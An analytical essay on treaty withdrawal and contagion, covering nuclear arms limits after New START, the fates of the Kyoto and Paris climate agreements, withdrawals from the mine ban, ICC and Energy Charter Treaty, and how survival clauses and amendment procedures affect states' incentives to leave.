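Russia and the United States may have kept to the limits for a time after the treaty ended. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on February 11 that Russia would respect them as long as the United States did, and that he expected the United States to do so for the foreseeable future. Without inspections or data exchanges, each side has to rely on its own intelligence to check the other's compliance.

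On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks." They agreed on no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump said that China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons, and that this would be hard for him. Xi did not repeat the usual demand that the two larger powers cut first, which may be a small opening. But the next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds to expect talks soon, either with the United States alone or with China included, the Russian news site Lenta.ru reported. In early December there were still no negotiations in any format, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

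### Where the outsider was a cause

| Decision | Outsider cited | Part the outsider most likely played |
|---|---|---|
| United States leaves the ABM Treaty, 2002 | North Korea, Iran | A cause, helped by Russia's weakness and its refusal to amend |
| United States leaves the INF Treaty, 2019 | China, Iran | China was a contributing cause, and Iran little more than a supporting argument |
| Russia revokes its test-ban ratification, 2023 | United States, as a state that never ratified | A justification |
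| Russia suspends New START, 2023 | Britain, France | A justification |
| United States lets New START's limits lapse, 2026 | China | A cause of the wish for a wider treaty, but a justification for refusing one more year |

The ABM Treaty is the clearest case of outsiders' conduct driving an exit, because the treaty banned the missile defenses the United States wanted to build against North Korea, and the United States built them after withdrawing.

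The INF Treaty is the hardest case to judge. If China had possessed no missiles of the kind it banned, Russia's breach would still have given the United States a lawful reason to leave. But the United States might have kept pressing Russia to comply, since it had little wish to put new missiles in Europe. If Russia had complied, the United States would still have objected to China's missiles, but Trump would have had to defy his allies to leave over them. The most plausible account is that the United States wanted to leave because of China's missiles and could justify leaving because Russia had broken the treaty.

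In 2026 the United States treated China's absence as a reason not to keep even an informal limit with Russia. Under such a policy, China loses little by staying out, unless it fears the American weapons that might follow. It can also demand a lot in return for joining, as it did when it asked for a cut of 2,000 weapons.

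## Why did Kyoto unravel when Paris has not?

Governments have also justified abandoning climate limits by pointing to large emitters that accepted none. The United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, and several other countries later gave up their Kyoto targets. The United States has left the Paris Agreement of 2015 twice, but no other party has followed. The two treaties have the same exit clauses, so the clauses cannot explain the difference.

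### How Kyoto lost its emitters

Kyoto gave targets only to industrialized countries, which promised to cut their combined emissions to about 5 percent below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. China and India joined without targets. Their exemption was the main objection in the United States, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), and President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001.

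Canada ratified the following year, knowing that its largest trading partner would stay out. Canada's target was to cut emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, but by 2010 they were about 17 percent above it. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw. He argued that Kyoto could not work because it did not cover the two largest emitters, the United States and China. He also said that to comply, Canada would have to buy emission credits from other countries at a cost of about 14 billion Canadian dollars.

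Canada gave one year's notice on December 15, 2011, and its withdrawal took effect sixteen days before the first commitment period ended. It therefore never faced a formal finding that it had missed its target, or the penalty, which was a deduction of 1.3 times the excess emissions from its next allowance. Suppose Canada's 1990 emissions count as 100, and it emitted 117 in each of the period's five years. Its target was 94 a year, so it would have exceeded the target by 115 in total, and the penalty would have been about 150. If it had accepted the same target for another five years, the penalty would have cut its allowance from 94 a year to about 64. But the penalty applied only to a state that accepted a second target, so a state that was far behind had a strong reason to refuse one.

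The cost of compliance and the 2006 election of a government that disliked the treaty explain Canada's withdrawal better than the American absence or China's rapid growth in emissions. China's growth was a newer development, but Canada had joined despite the American absence, so that absence cannot be why it changed its position.

Japan's case is stronger evidence that outsiders mattered. In December 2010 it declared that it would not take a second target under any circumstances, and complained that the countries with targets produced only about 27 percent of the world's energy-related carbon dioxide. Japan went on to meet its first target, partly with purchased credits, so it was not escaping a penalty. The Fukushima accident, which led Japan to shut down its nuclear plants, happened three months after the announcement and so cannot explain it. Russia also refused a second target, although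 its emissions were still far below the 1990 level and another target would not necessarily have been hard to meet. New Zealand declined one in November 2012.

These three countries did not withdraw from Kyoto. The first targets expired at the end of 2012, and new ones required a state to accept an amendment, so a government that wanted no limit could do nothing. At 2010 emission levels, the first period covered about a quarter of world emissions, and would have covered roughly 40 percent if the United States had taken part. The second period, from 2013 to 2020, covered about 15 percent. The amendment that created it entered into force on December 31, 2020, the last day of the period.

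Canada, Japan, Russia and New Zealand all still made voluntary pledges for 2020. Japan pledged to cut emissions 25 percent from the 1990 level. In 2013 it replaced that pledge with a target of 3.8 percent below 2005, which allowed emissions slightly above those of 1990, and it faced no penalty. Under the Paris Agreement, all parties make pledges of this kind.

### The United States leaves Paris twice

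President Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but a party cannot give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement enters into force for that party. The United States gave notice in November 2019 and left a year later, the day after the election that Trump lost. Joe Biden moved to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States became a party again 30 days later.

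The second US exit was faster because the three-year wait before a state can give notice had already passed. Trump gave notice on January 27, 2025, and it took effect exactly a year later, according to the United Nations' official notification to the other parties, *United States of America* (2025). A state that rejoins must wait another three years before giving notice. That wait and the year's notice together last slightly longer than a presidential term, so a president who rejoins on the first day can keep the country in until the next inauguration.

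The United States is the only country ever to have left the Paris Agreement, as ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)* noted in January 2026. The agreement still had 194 parties in November, according to *Ten years of the Paris Agreement* (2026), which Dominican Republic Post reprinted from Al Jazeera. The other countries outside it are Iran, Libya and Yemen, according to VOVWORLD's *US to withdraw from climate deal on Jan. 27, 2026, says UN*.

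Politicians in at least three other countries have raised the possibility of leaving the Paris Agreement. Jair Bolsonaro did so in his 2018 campaign for president of Brazil, but kept Brazil in after he won. Early in 2025 Indonesia's climate envoy, Hashim Djojohadikusumo, asked why his country should comply if the United States did not, but Indonesia has stayed. Argentina recalled its delegation from the UN climate summit in November 2024 and said it was reconsidering its climate policy. It has stayed too, but *Falta de ambición* (Avramow 2026) reports that it filed its new pledge two years late and with a looser limit on emissions.

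In 2026 the United States went further by moving to leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty underlying both Kyoto and Paris. No other country has ever announced that it would leave. The United States gave notice on February 27, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). The practical effect will be small, because the United States had already stopped paying its share of the budget, reporting its emissions and attending the summits.

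But this departure may be harder to reverse. Only parties to the convention can join Paris, and the U.S. Senate approved the convention in 1992 by a vote of 92 to 0. Experts cited by Carbon Brief disagree about whether a future president would need another two-thirds vote to rejoin, and no court has ruled on the question. Sue Biniaz, a former American negotiator, and the law professor Oona Hathaway think the original approval would still be valid. Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge expert on the negotiations, thinks a new vote would be necessary and sees "no way back" for the United States.

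The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections does not change the United States' status under the Paris Agreement. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari, at that month's climate summit in Turkey, called the result a chance to start preparing a return. But she predicted that the country could resume a leading role only under a Democratic administration in 2029.

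### Two treaties with the same exit clause

| | Kyoto | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Who has a target | Industrialized countries | Every party is expected to set one |
| Who chooses it | Governments negotiated the targets together | Each government chooses its own |
| Must a party meet it? | Yes | No, but it must file a pledge and report on progress |
| Penalty for missing it | 1.3 times the shortfall, taken from the next period's allowance | None |
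| What happens next | Targets expire, and states must accept new ones by amendment | Each party files a new pledge every five years |
| Exit | After three years, with one year's notice | The same |

A Kyoto party that found its target too expensive had to miss it, buy credits or leave. A Paris party has the easier option of filing a weaker pledge. Each pledge is supposed to go further than the last, but a government faces no penalty if its pledge doesn't. In effect, every party has an escape clause it can use without giving a reason.

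Emission cuts are a public good, so one country's departure need not drive others out. But costly binding targets can give other parties a reason to leave too, because a factory in a country with a target may lose business to a competitor in a country without one. Canada was especially exposed to such competition because it sold most of its exports to the United States. A party that can choose its own pledge can allow for this competition beforehand or loosen the pledge later.

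Negotiators therefore have to trade deeper cuts against wider membership. Suppose one treaty requires countries with 15 percent of world emissions to cut them by 20 percent, which lowers the world total by 3 percent. A second treaty covering 85 percent of emissions does better only if its parties cut their emissions by more than about 3.5 percent beyond what they would have cut anyway.

### Why have the other parties stayed?

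The simplest explanation is that the Paris pledges require little of governments, so a government would gain little by leaving. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), by a group of independent analysts, supports this. It projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, so the targets, taken together, require very little that governments are not already doing.

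Canada left Kyoto and New Zealand refused a second Kyoto target, but both have stayed in Paris while the United States has left. They have stayed even though Climate Action Tracker now lists them, with the United States, among the countries rolling back their climate policies "at a staggering level." Russia also refused a new Kyoto target, but it joined Paris in October 2019, after Trump had said the United States was leaving.

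Cost explains only part of the difference. Russia could have met another Kyoto target cheaply, so it may have objected to being bound at all while larger emitters were not. The United States left the Paris Agreement even though it required almost nothing of the country. When President Barack Obama joined without a Senate vote, he argued that the agreement imposed no binding obligations on the United States. Trump gained politically from leaving whether or not the pledge cost anything. *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026) quotes him calling global warming the "greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world."

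A second explanation is that parties fear for their reputation. Paris relies on public reporting and international pressure, and everyone can see when a party leaves. Leaving can also put trade agreements at risk. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron said France would not sign a trade agreement between the European Union and a South American bloc if Brazil left Paris. Brazil stayed, though it is hard to know whether it would have left otherwise.

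Reputation has done much less to improve the pledges. Governments completed their first joint review of progress in 2023, but the 2035 targets that followed left Climate Action Tracker's warming projection unchanged at 2.6°C. This does not rule out the second explanation, because a weak pledge is harder to condemn than an exit when governments disagree about what a fair share is. Concern for reputation may keep a government from leaving over an undemanding pledge without making it accept a demanding one.

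The third explanation is that cheaper clean energy has reduced what a government could gain by leaving. Depledge told Carbon Brief that an American departure would have been "a serious threat" ten years earlier but no longer was, because the world was already well on its way to a low-carbon economy. According to Climate Action Tracker, clean sources met all of the growth in global electricity demand in 2025.

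Cheap solar and wind power probably did more to lower emissions than to keep countries in the Paris Agreement. Clean energy was more expensive when the United States first left, and no other country followed it then either. Saudi Arabia and Russia, which depend on selling oil and gas, have much to lose from cheap clean energy, but they have stayed.

Some governments may also have stayed in Paris because they expected the United States to return, as it did in 2021. John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, told Gelles and Friedman that he thought other countries would welcome it back. Kyoto's parties had less reason to expect a U.S. return, because the U.S. Senate had voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries.

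### Has Paris lost effort instead of members?

The number of members may be a poor measure of whether an agreement is unraveling. Only Canada ever formally withdrew from Kyoto, and only one party has left Paris. Kyoto unraveled because states declined to take new targets. Many parties to Paris have done the equivalent by filing late or weak pledges, or none at all.

New pledges, called nationally determined contributions (NDCs), were due in February 2025, as GreenTech Lead's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* notes. That autumn only 60 parties, with 63 percent of world emissions, had filed targets for 2035, according to Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to ‘move the needle’ on warming*. By the end of March 2026 the number had risen to 104 of the 180 parties with an active pledge, according to *The new NDCs for 2035* (2026) from PBL, a Dutch government research agency. In October 2026, twenty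 months after the deadline, about a third of countries had still filed nothing new. That is a larger share than the four industrialized countries that gave up their Kyoto targets represented, but the missing countries are mostly smaller emitters.

The pledges that did arrive were weak. The International Energy Agency's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* finds that they would not cut emissions any faster each year than the previous ones. The UN Environment Programme's 2026 assessment, summarized in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), projects that world emissions would fall 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035 if governments carried out the pledges in full. Emissions would need to fall 45 percent for warming to peak at 1.7 or 1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100.

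So the objection is largely right about depth, but the American exits did not necessarily cause the loss of effort. *5 years of fighting climate change haven't done much* (Fraser, Borenstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that projected warming fell by about a full degree in the five years after the Paris Agreement. The United States was preparing to leave for most of that time, and progress stalled in 2021, the year it came back. If its departures had discouraged other countries, the opposite pattern would be more likely.

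Emissions in 2025 also support this. The United States added 133 million tons, about 70 percent of the combined increase in countries where emissions rose. Borenstein's *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026) reports that every other economy among the twenty largest cut its emissions or slowed their growth. The direct effect of the American exit on warming is also small. Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American targets adds 0.06 to 0.07°C to projected warming, while UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) put the increase at about 0.1°C.

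A single year may be too short to show an effect, though, and the United States can pressure other countries as well as set an example. In 2025 it threatened tariffs and visa restrictions against countries that backed a plan to cut emissions from shipping, and governments delayed the plan. Countries can also stay in Paris and do little, and Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, told Carbon Brief that reluctant countries could use a long American absence as an excuse for doing so.

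### What evidence would separate the explanations?

The explanations are hard to test while only one country has left Paris, but they lead to different predictions. If parties stay because their pledges require little of them, some should threaten to leave when pledges become more demanding. Court rulings may test this. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that governments are not entirely free to choose how much they pledge and must make a serious effort to meet their pledges. If national courts began to enforce that view and governments responded by talking about withdrawal, this would be strong evidence that undemanding pledges had kept them in.

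If reputation and trade matter more than clean energy, the next countries to leave Paris should be those that sell little to Europe and receive little climate aid. If clean energy matters more, exporters of oil, gas and coal should leave first, and countries where clean power is cheapest should deepen their pledges most.

The American exit from the convention in February 2027 will test whether the hope that the United States will return has kept other countries from leaving. If governments come to believe that it cannot rejoin without a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and some then leave even though their pledges cost no more to meet than before, that hope probably mattered. If they all stay but file weaker pledges for 2040, it will be harder to tell whether the American exit is the cause, because pledges were already weak while the United States was a party.

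## Do withdrawals spread from state to state?

No party followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement. But over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, five states gave notice that they were leaving the Ottawa Convention. This looks like a cascade, but it could also have been a common shock, with Russia's war moving each state separately, or a plan the states made together. The difference matters to the remaining parties because a cascade can reach states that the original threat never touched, while a shock or a plan normally stops with the states directly involved.

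### How to tell a cascade from a common shock

Dates alone rarely show whether one withdrawal led to another. A government that announces its exit two weeks after a neighbor may have copied that neighbor, or the two may have finished similar reviews at about the same time.

| Evidence | Cascade | Joint planning | Common shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Each state decides after an earlier departure | States announce together | States decide after the same event, in no particular order |
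| Stated reasons | Later leavers point to the earlier exits or what they lost by them | States issue a joint statement | States cite the same event |
| Ties between leavers | They depend on each other's restraint, or compete | They are allies or belong to the same bloc | They face the same danger, even if they have few ties |
| States that stayed | Those with few ties to the leavers | Those outside the plan | Those the event did not affect |

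The reasons governments give for withdrawing are the weakest of these kinds of evidence, since a government that followed its neighbor would rather cite a threat than admit to imitation. Evidence from the states that stayed is more useful. If a shock drove the exits, states hit just as hard should have left too, whether or not they had close ties to the states that left.

### Russia's neighbors and the mine ban

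Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland joined the Ottawa Convention between 2003 and 2012. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2025) reports that they began to reconsider after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. On March 18, 2025, the defense ministers of all but Finland unanimously recommended leaving (Polish Ministry of National Defence, *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence*, 2025). Finland announced its own plan two weeks later. The three Baltic states submitted their withdrawal notices on June 27, Finland on July 10 and Poland on August 20 (Human Rights Watch, *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban*, 2025). All five exits had taken effect by February 20, 2026.

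The joint statement is direct evidence of planning, and the official notices are consistent with states reacting to a common shock. Poland blamed Russia and Belarus, and said that hostile states might exploit the "military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint" (United Nations' *Poland* (2025)). Finland cited the worse security situation and the need to prepare for "long-lasting and large-scale warfare" (United Nations' *Finland* (2025)). Neither notice mentioned another party's departure. All five states also faced the same deadline, because they could not leave during an armed conflict.

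The invasion does not explain why the five governments waited three years to leave. This may be partly because each found it easier to leave with the others, since critics would have to divide their attention among them. Lithuania had also tested the reaction by leaving a separate convention on cluster munitions, a withdrawal that took effect twelve days before the joint statement. This is a kind of influence, but it is very different from a cascade in which each exit endangers the next state, since Estonia was no less safe after Latvia left. Of the five, Finland is the most likely to have followed the others, but its ministers had publicly discussed leaving since late 2024.

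Norway is the most useful comparison. It borders Russia and belongs to the same alliance as the five states that left, so it felt the same shock and had close ties to them, yet it stayed. Foreign Minister Espen Barth Eide told Reuters that Norway already had very advanced weapons that could attack from land, air and sea, and that weakening the ban would reduce the stigma on mines everywhere. Norway's border with Russia is also only about 200 kilometers long and lies in the far north, while Finland's is more than 1,300 kilometers long. The shock seems to have led states to leave only if they thought mines would help them stop a land invasion.

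Norway (2025) warned the other parties of "knock-on effects," but so far there have been few among the members. The five departures were the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), but the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in the same year. The convention still had 162 parties in December 2026, according to *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (Global Rift, 2026). It had 166 a year earlier, so the five departures alone would have left 161.

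Withdrawals may do damage that a count of members doesn't show. Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start making mines again, and on December 2, 2025, the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a policy allowing wider use of them. The United States was never a party, and its policy on mines has often changed with its presidents, so the European exits may not have caused the order, though they probably made it less embarrassing.

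### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. States join it by ratifying a treaty, the Rome Statute, and can leave on a year's notice. Burundi's parliament voted to leave on October 12, 2016. South Africa gave notice a week later, and Gambia announced its withdrawal within a week of that. Many Africans complained that the court prosecuted almost only Africans, and in 2017 the press reported plans for a mass withdrawal.

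Burundi's vote may have affected the timing of the other two announcements, but each of the three governments had its own reasons to leave the court. The court's prosecutor had begun examining political violence in Burundi that April. South Africa had failed to arrest Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, when he visited in 2015, and said that its duties to the court conflicted with the immunity it owed a foreign head of state. Gambia's ruler, Yahya Jammeh, had a long record of abuses and accused the court of persecuting Africans.

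South Africa and Gambia then revoked their withdrawal notices. South Africa did so on March 7, 2017, after a South African court ruled in February that the government could not withdraw without parliament's approval. Jammeh lost an election in December 2016, and his successor revoked Gambia's notice two months later. At the time of Helfer's survey, only Burundi had left, out of more than thirty African members. Kenya, Uganda and Namibia had all talked of leaving, but none did. A shared complaint was not enough to make governments leave when their own leaders were in no immediate trouble with the court.

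Later announcements show the same pattern:

- The Philippines gave notice in March 2018, five weeks after the prosecutor opened an examination of President Rodrigo Duterte's "war on drugs," and left a year later.
- Hungary announced its withdrawal in April 2025, while hosting Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, whom the court wanted arrested. It gave formal notice on June 2, starting a one-year clock.
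- Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, all under military rule, jointly declared in September 2025 that they were leaving at once, although the Rome Statute requires a year's notice.

The Philippines and Hungary had little connection with each other or with the African states, and each acted when the court threatened its leader or an ally. The three Sahel governments were planning together, and had already left West Africa's regional bloc, the Economic Community of West African States, and formed their own alliance. None of these announcements is good evidence of a cascade, even though they look like one when listed together.

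### The European exits from the Energy Charter Treaty

The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 protects foreign investors in energy and lets them sue governments before international arbitrators. It was meant to make Western companies willing to invest in the former Soviet bloc, but investors increasingly used it against Western European states. In 2021, for example, the German company RWE claimed about €1.4 billion from the Netherlands over the Dutch plan to stop burning coal for electricity. Italy had left the treaty in 2016, mostly to save money, and no other country followed for years.

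In June 2022 the parties agreed on a draft reform. Several European governments thought it still protected fossil fuels for too long. Between August and November, Poland, Spain, the Netherlands, France, Slovenia, Germany and Luxembourg announced or began their withdrawals. These withdrawals look like responses to a common shock, since the disappointing reform and new climate laws affected all seven countries.

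But their decisions also changed the position of other parties. France, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands refused to back the reform in the European Union's internal vote that November. Without their votes the EU could not support it, so the other parties could not adopt it on schedule. Britain had wanted the reformed treaty, and with the reform blocked, it announced in February 2024 that it would leave. The EU gave notice that June, though it let member states that wanted the reform remain. By the end of June 2025 the withdrawals of France, Germany, Poland, Luxembourg, Slovenia, Portugal, Spain, Britain, the Netherlands and the EU had taken effect.

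Britain's exit is the best example of a cascade in these three treaties. Britain left because earlier departures had taken away the option it preferred, not because its neighbors had gained an advantage over it. The withdrawals did not spread beyond Europe. Japan and Turkey, which had no part in the EU's vote and were under less pressure to end fossil-fuel protection, stayed in the treaty.

### How common is contagion?

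In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) looked for contagion among 387 withdrawals from formal international organizations between 1914 and 2022. They found three to four withdrawals a year, with no recent increase. Most involved one state with a particular complaint about one organization. Many apparent waves were a single country leaving several organizations at once, as Canada did when it cut its budget in the early 2010s.

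Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas did find exceptions. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight other states, including Lithuania and Slovakia, left over the next five years. They call this "a virtual domino effect" and conclude that exits by powerful states make others more likely to leave. But they acknowledge that the states that leave may share a complaint. Disputes over whaling quotas in 1959 and 1982 each led several states to leave the International Whaling Commission because of the commission's own decisions. Withdrawals also peaked around the Second World War and the start of the Cold War, when countries were dividing into hostile camps.

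An earlier study by the same two researchers found that one exit raises the chance of another. Most exits could still have no followers. Suppose an organization has 25 members, each with a 0.1 percent chance of leaving in any year, and one exit doubles the chance for the rest. The probability that at least one of the remaining 24 leaves within a year rises from about 2.4 to 4.7 percent, so about 95 percent of exits would have no follower in that time.

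Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also found that states losing power relative to others were more likely to withdraw. They argue that a declining state threatens to leave now because it has more bargaining leverage than it will have later. This resembles the logic of preventive war, except that the state wants better terms from its partners rather than protection from an outsider. Bargaining helps explain why governments carry out only about one in ten withdrawal threats, and why about half of the states that leave later return. But the data cover organizations with secretariats and regular meetings, and a state that leaves an arms control treaty out of fear may be less interested in bargaining.

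### What the leaver loses

If governments see that a state suffered for leaving a treaty, they have a reason not to follow. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt (2023) used multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations to test for one kind of loss, whether a withdrawing state's former partners became less willing to join treaties it had already ratified.

The method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes among states that were in the abandoned treaty with changes among similar states that were not. If ratifications fall by 10 percent in the first group and 2 percent in the second, the estimated effect of the exit is a drop of 8 percentage points. Without the second group, a general decline in treaty-making could be mistaken for punishment for the exit.

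After a state left a treaty, its former partners ratified 7 to 8 percent fewer treaties with it, while states outside the treaty did not change their behavior. The working-paper version of Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* gives figures for an average treaty, which has about 25 members. Over seven years, those members would normally make 368 ratifications of the leaver's other treaties, but after an exit they make 339, or about one fewer each. The decline began only after the exit was announced, which counts against the idea that relations had already soured and led to the exit.

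The penalty is real but small, and a state that feared invasion would hardly stay in a mine ban to avoid it. The figures may also be a poor guide to arms limits, since only nine of the 222 exits that Schmidt studied were from security treaties. Schmidt included only the first exit from each treaty, so that expectations of further departures would not distort the result. The main estimate therefore does not show whether later states to leave suffer less than the first, as they would have to if withdrawals spread by weakening the stigma of leaving.

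Other losses are similarly modest. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) reports that investors saw states that withdrew as riskier and that these states were less likely to be elected to the UN Security Council, but that states leaving economic organizations suffered limited material harm on average.

### Why some waves stopped

The mine-ban and ICC waves of withdrawals stopped mainly because most remaining members did not share the leavers' problem. Few of the Ottawa Convention's parties expect a Russian invasion, and few of the ICC's members had leaders under investigation. In terms of the threshold model, a wide gap separated the states closest to leaving from the rest. Exits by the first group did little to close it, because a South American member, like Estonia, had little need for Poland to forgo mines.

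The notice period also gave governments time to change course. If South Africa and Gambia could have left the ICC immediately, the court ruling and the election would have come after they had left, and both would have had to rejoin. Notice helps most when domestic opinion is divided. It did not stop the Baltic states, Finland or Poland, which had firmly decided to leave before their six-month notice periods began.

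A painful exit can also discourage other states from leaving. Walter's *Brexit Domino?* found that voters elsewhere became more supportive of leaving when a departing country seemed to do well, and less supportive when it seemed to do badly. Arias's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* reports that public support for cooperation abroad largely survives an American exit, and judges a cascade of withdrawals unlikely. Both studies concern public opinion, which probably matters more when a state decides whether to stay in a trade bloc or climate treaty than when it makes a military decision out of fear.

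### How survival clauses change the gain from leaving

A survival clause keeps some obligations in force for years after a party withdraws. Such clauses are common in investment treaties, and Helfer notes that they typically last ten to twenty years. Article 47 of the Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for twenty years after a state's withdrawal takes effect. France's withdrawal took effect in December 2023, so existing investors can rely on the treaty against it until December 2043.

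The survival clause allowed the British oil company Rockhopper to sue Italy in 2017, after Italy's exit had taken effect, for refusing permission for an offshore oil project. In 2022 arbitrators awarded the company about €190 million plus interest. A review committee annulled the award in 2025, but for reasons unrelated to the survival clause.

Suppose a treaty costs a state 10 a year in claims from existing investors, indefinitely, and the state values each year's cost at 95 percent of the previous year's. The total burden is worth 200. If the state can leave with one year's notice, it escapes 190 of that. If a clause protects existing investors for a further twenty years, the gain from leaving falls to about 68. If leaving would also do 100 worth of damage to the state's relations and reputation, it would withdraw only if the treaty had no such clause.

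The clause is meant to discourage exits, but it is less effective if states leave together, so it can give them a reason to coordinate. Suppose half of the claims come from investors in other departing countries, and these countries agree to drop the clause among themselves. The gain rises to about 129, which makes leaving worthwhile again. In June 2024, nearly all EU governments tried something similar by declaring that the clause did not apply to claims by EU investors against EU states. Arbitrators have mostly rejected that view of the treaty, so the benefit is uncertain.

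It can also make them leave sooner. The twenty years start only when the exit takes effect, and every investment made before that date is protected. Waiting therefore hurts a government that expects to leave eventually. The example leaves out this effect and the immediate benefit that investments made after the exit have no protection.

Under the ICC's survival rule, a state that leaves must still cooperate with investigations that began while it was a party, and the court can continue considering matters already before it. ICC judges authorized an investigation of Burundi two days before its exit took effect. In March 2025, six years after the Philippines left, Philippine police arrested Duterte and sent him to The Hague to face charges over killings committed while the country was a member. A leader who withdraws to avoid prosecution may gain very little. But Duterte's arrest depended on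 a later government that had fallen out with him, and Burundi's government has not handed anyone over.

Survival clauses suit obligations toward investors or victims, who lose their protection if a state can leave. They suit arms limits less well when the threat comes from a state outside the treaty. If the Ottawa Convention had contained a twenty-year survival clause, Finland could not have laid anti-personnel mines until 2046, while Russia, which is not a party, would have remained free to use them. Finland might never have joined on those terms.

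## Can changing a treaty's terms prevent withdrawal?

A survival clause reduces what a party gains by leaving. Treaty members can also keep a dissatisfied party by changing the limit it objects to. Negotiators set limits to suit the technology and rivals of their time. If those change and the limits do not, a party that finds the limits too strict must put up with them, break them or leave.

Suppose a party gains 6 a year from its partners' restraint. The burden of its own restraint is 2 in the first year and grows by 2 each year because an outsider's technology keeps improving. The party is 4 better off in the treaty in the first year, breaks even in the third and is 2 worse off in the fourth, when it has a reason to leave. If the partners then loosen the limit, its burden might fall back to 2 and its gain to 4, leaving it 2 a year better off inside. A party that expects this change after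 one bad year will probably wait for it. If the change comes only after three bad years, the party loses 12 in total and needs another six years to recover it.

Helfer classifies amendment as a collective form of flexibility, which generally reduces risk for all parties, while an escape clause or withdrawal right typically helps only the state that uses it. But a collective change needs the consent of other parties, and treaties differ in how much consent they require.

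### Amendment with ratification

An ordinary amendment is slow because governments must first agree on a text and then ratify it at home. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) is a well-documented example. It originally covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, which destroy the atmosphere's ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. Manufacturers replaced many of these chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate.

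Negotiating limits on HFCs took seven years, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The parties adopted the amendment on October 15, 2016, and it entered into force on January 1, 2019, but only for the states that had ratified it. By November 2026, 176 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties had done so, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* (2026). Kyoto's second set of targets took eight years to enter into force.

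### How the ozone treaty adjusts its limits

The Montreal Protocol has a faster procedure, called adjustment, for changing the limits on chemicals it already covers:

1. Expert panels review the science, technology and economics at least every four years.
2. The secretariat sends any proposed change to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they cannot, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.
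4. The UN Secretary-General notifies the parties, and the change normally binds all of them six months later, including any that voted against it.

If 110 developing and 40 industrialized countries vote, an adjustment needs 100 votes, including at least 56 from developing countries and 21 from industrialized ones. Twenty industrialized countries could therefore block a change that the other 130 countries supported, but no country could block it alone.

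The parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted a set of adjustments on December 7, 1995, and most of them entered into force for every party eight months later, on August 5, 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). In September 2007 the parties agreed to phase out hydrochlorofluorocarbons, an earlier group of CFC substitutes, about ten years sooner than planned. Japan put that change into effect on May 14, 2008, according to its Ministry of the Environment's *Notification of the Partial Amendment of Matters Provided by the Law* (2008). By contrast, only 132 of the 191 parties had ratified the 1999 Beijing amendment when they met in 2007, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 19* (2007).

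These adjustments mostly tightened the limits. The 1987 text required industrialized countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and two rounds of adjustment changed this to a complete phase-out by 1996. Substitutes had made deeper cuts cheaper, so few governments had reason to resist. But a party threatened by an outsider's technology usually wants a looser limit, and its partners may be less willing to agree to that.

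The parties to the ozone treaty have also made exceptions for members that found a limit too strict. Industrialized countries were due to stop using methyl bromide, a pesticide, in 2005, but some of their farmers had no good substitute. The parties could not agree on exemptions at their 2003 meeting, so they held an extra meeting in March 2004. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, they allowed exemptions for one year and capped new production for exempted uses at 30 percent of the 1991 level.

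No party has ever left the Montreal Protocol, but adjustment is only one possible reason. Cheap substitutes made compliance easier, and a fund pays developing countries' additional costs. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund's next three years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The treaty also restricts trade in the chemicals it controls with states outside it.

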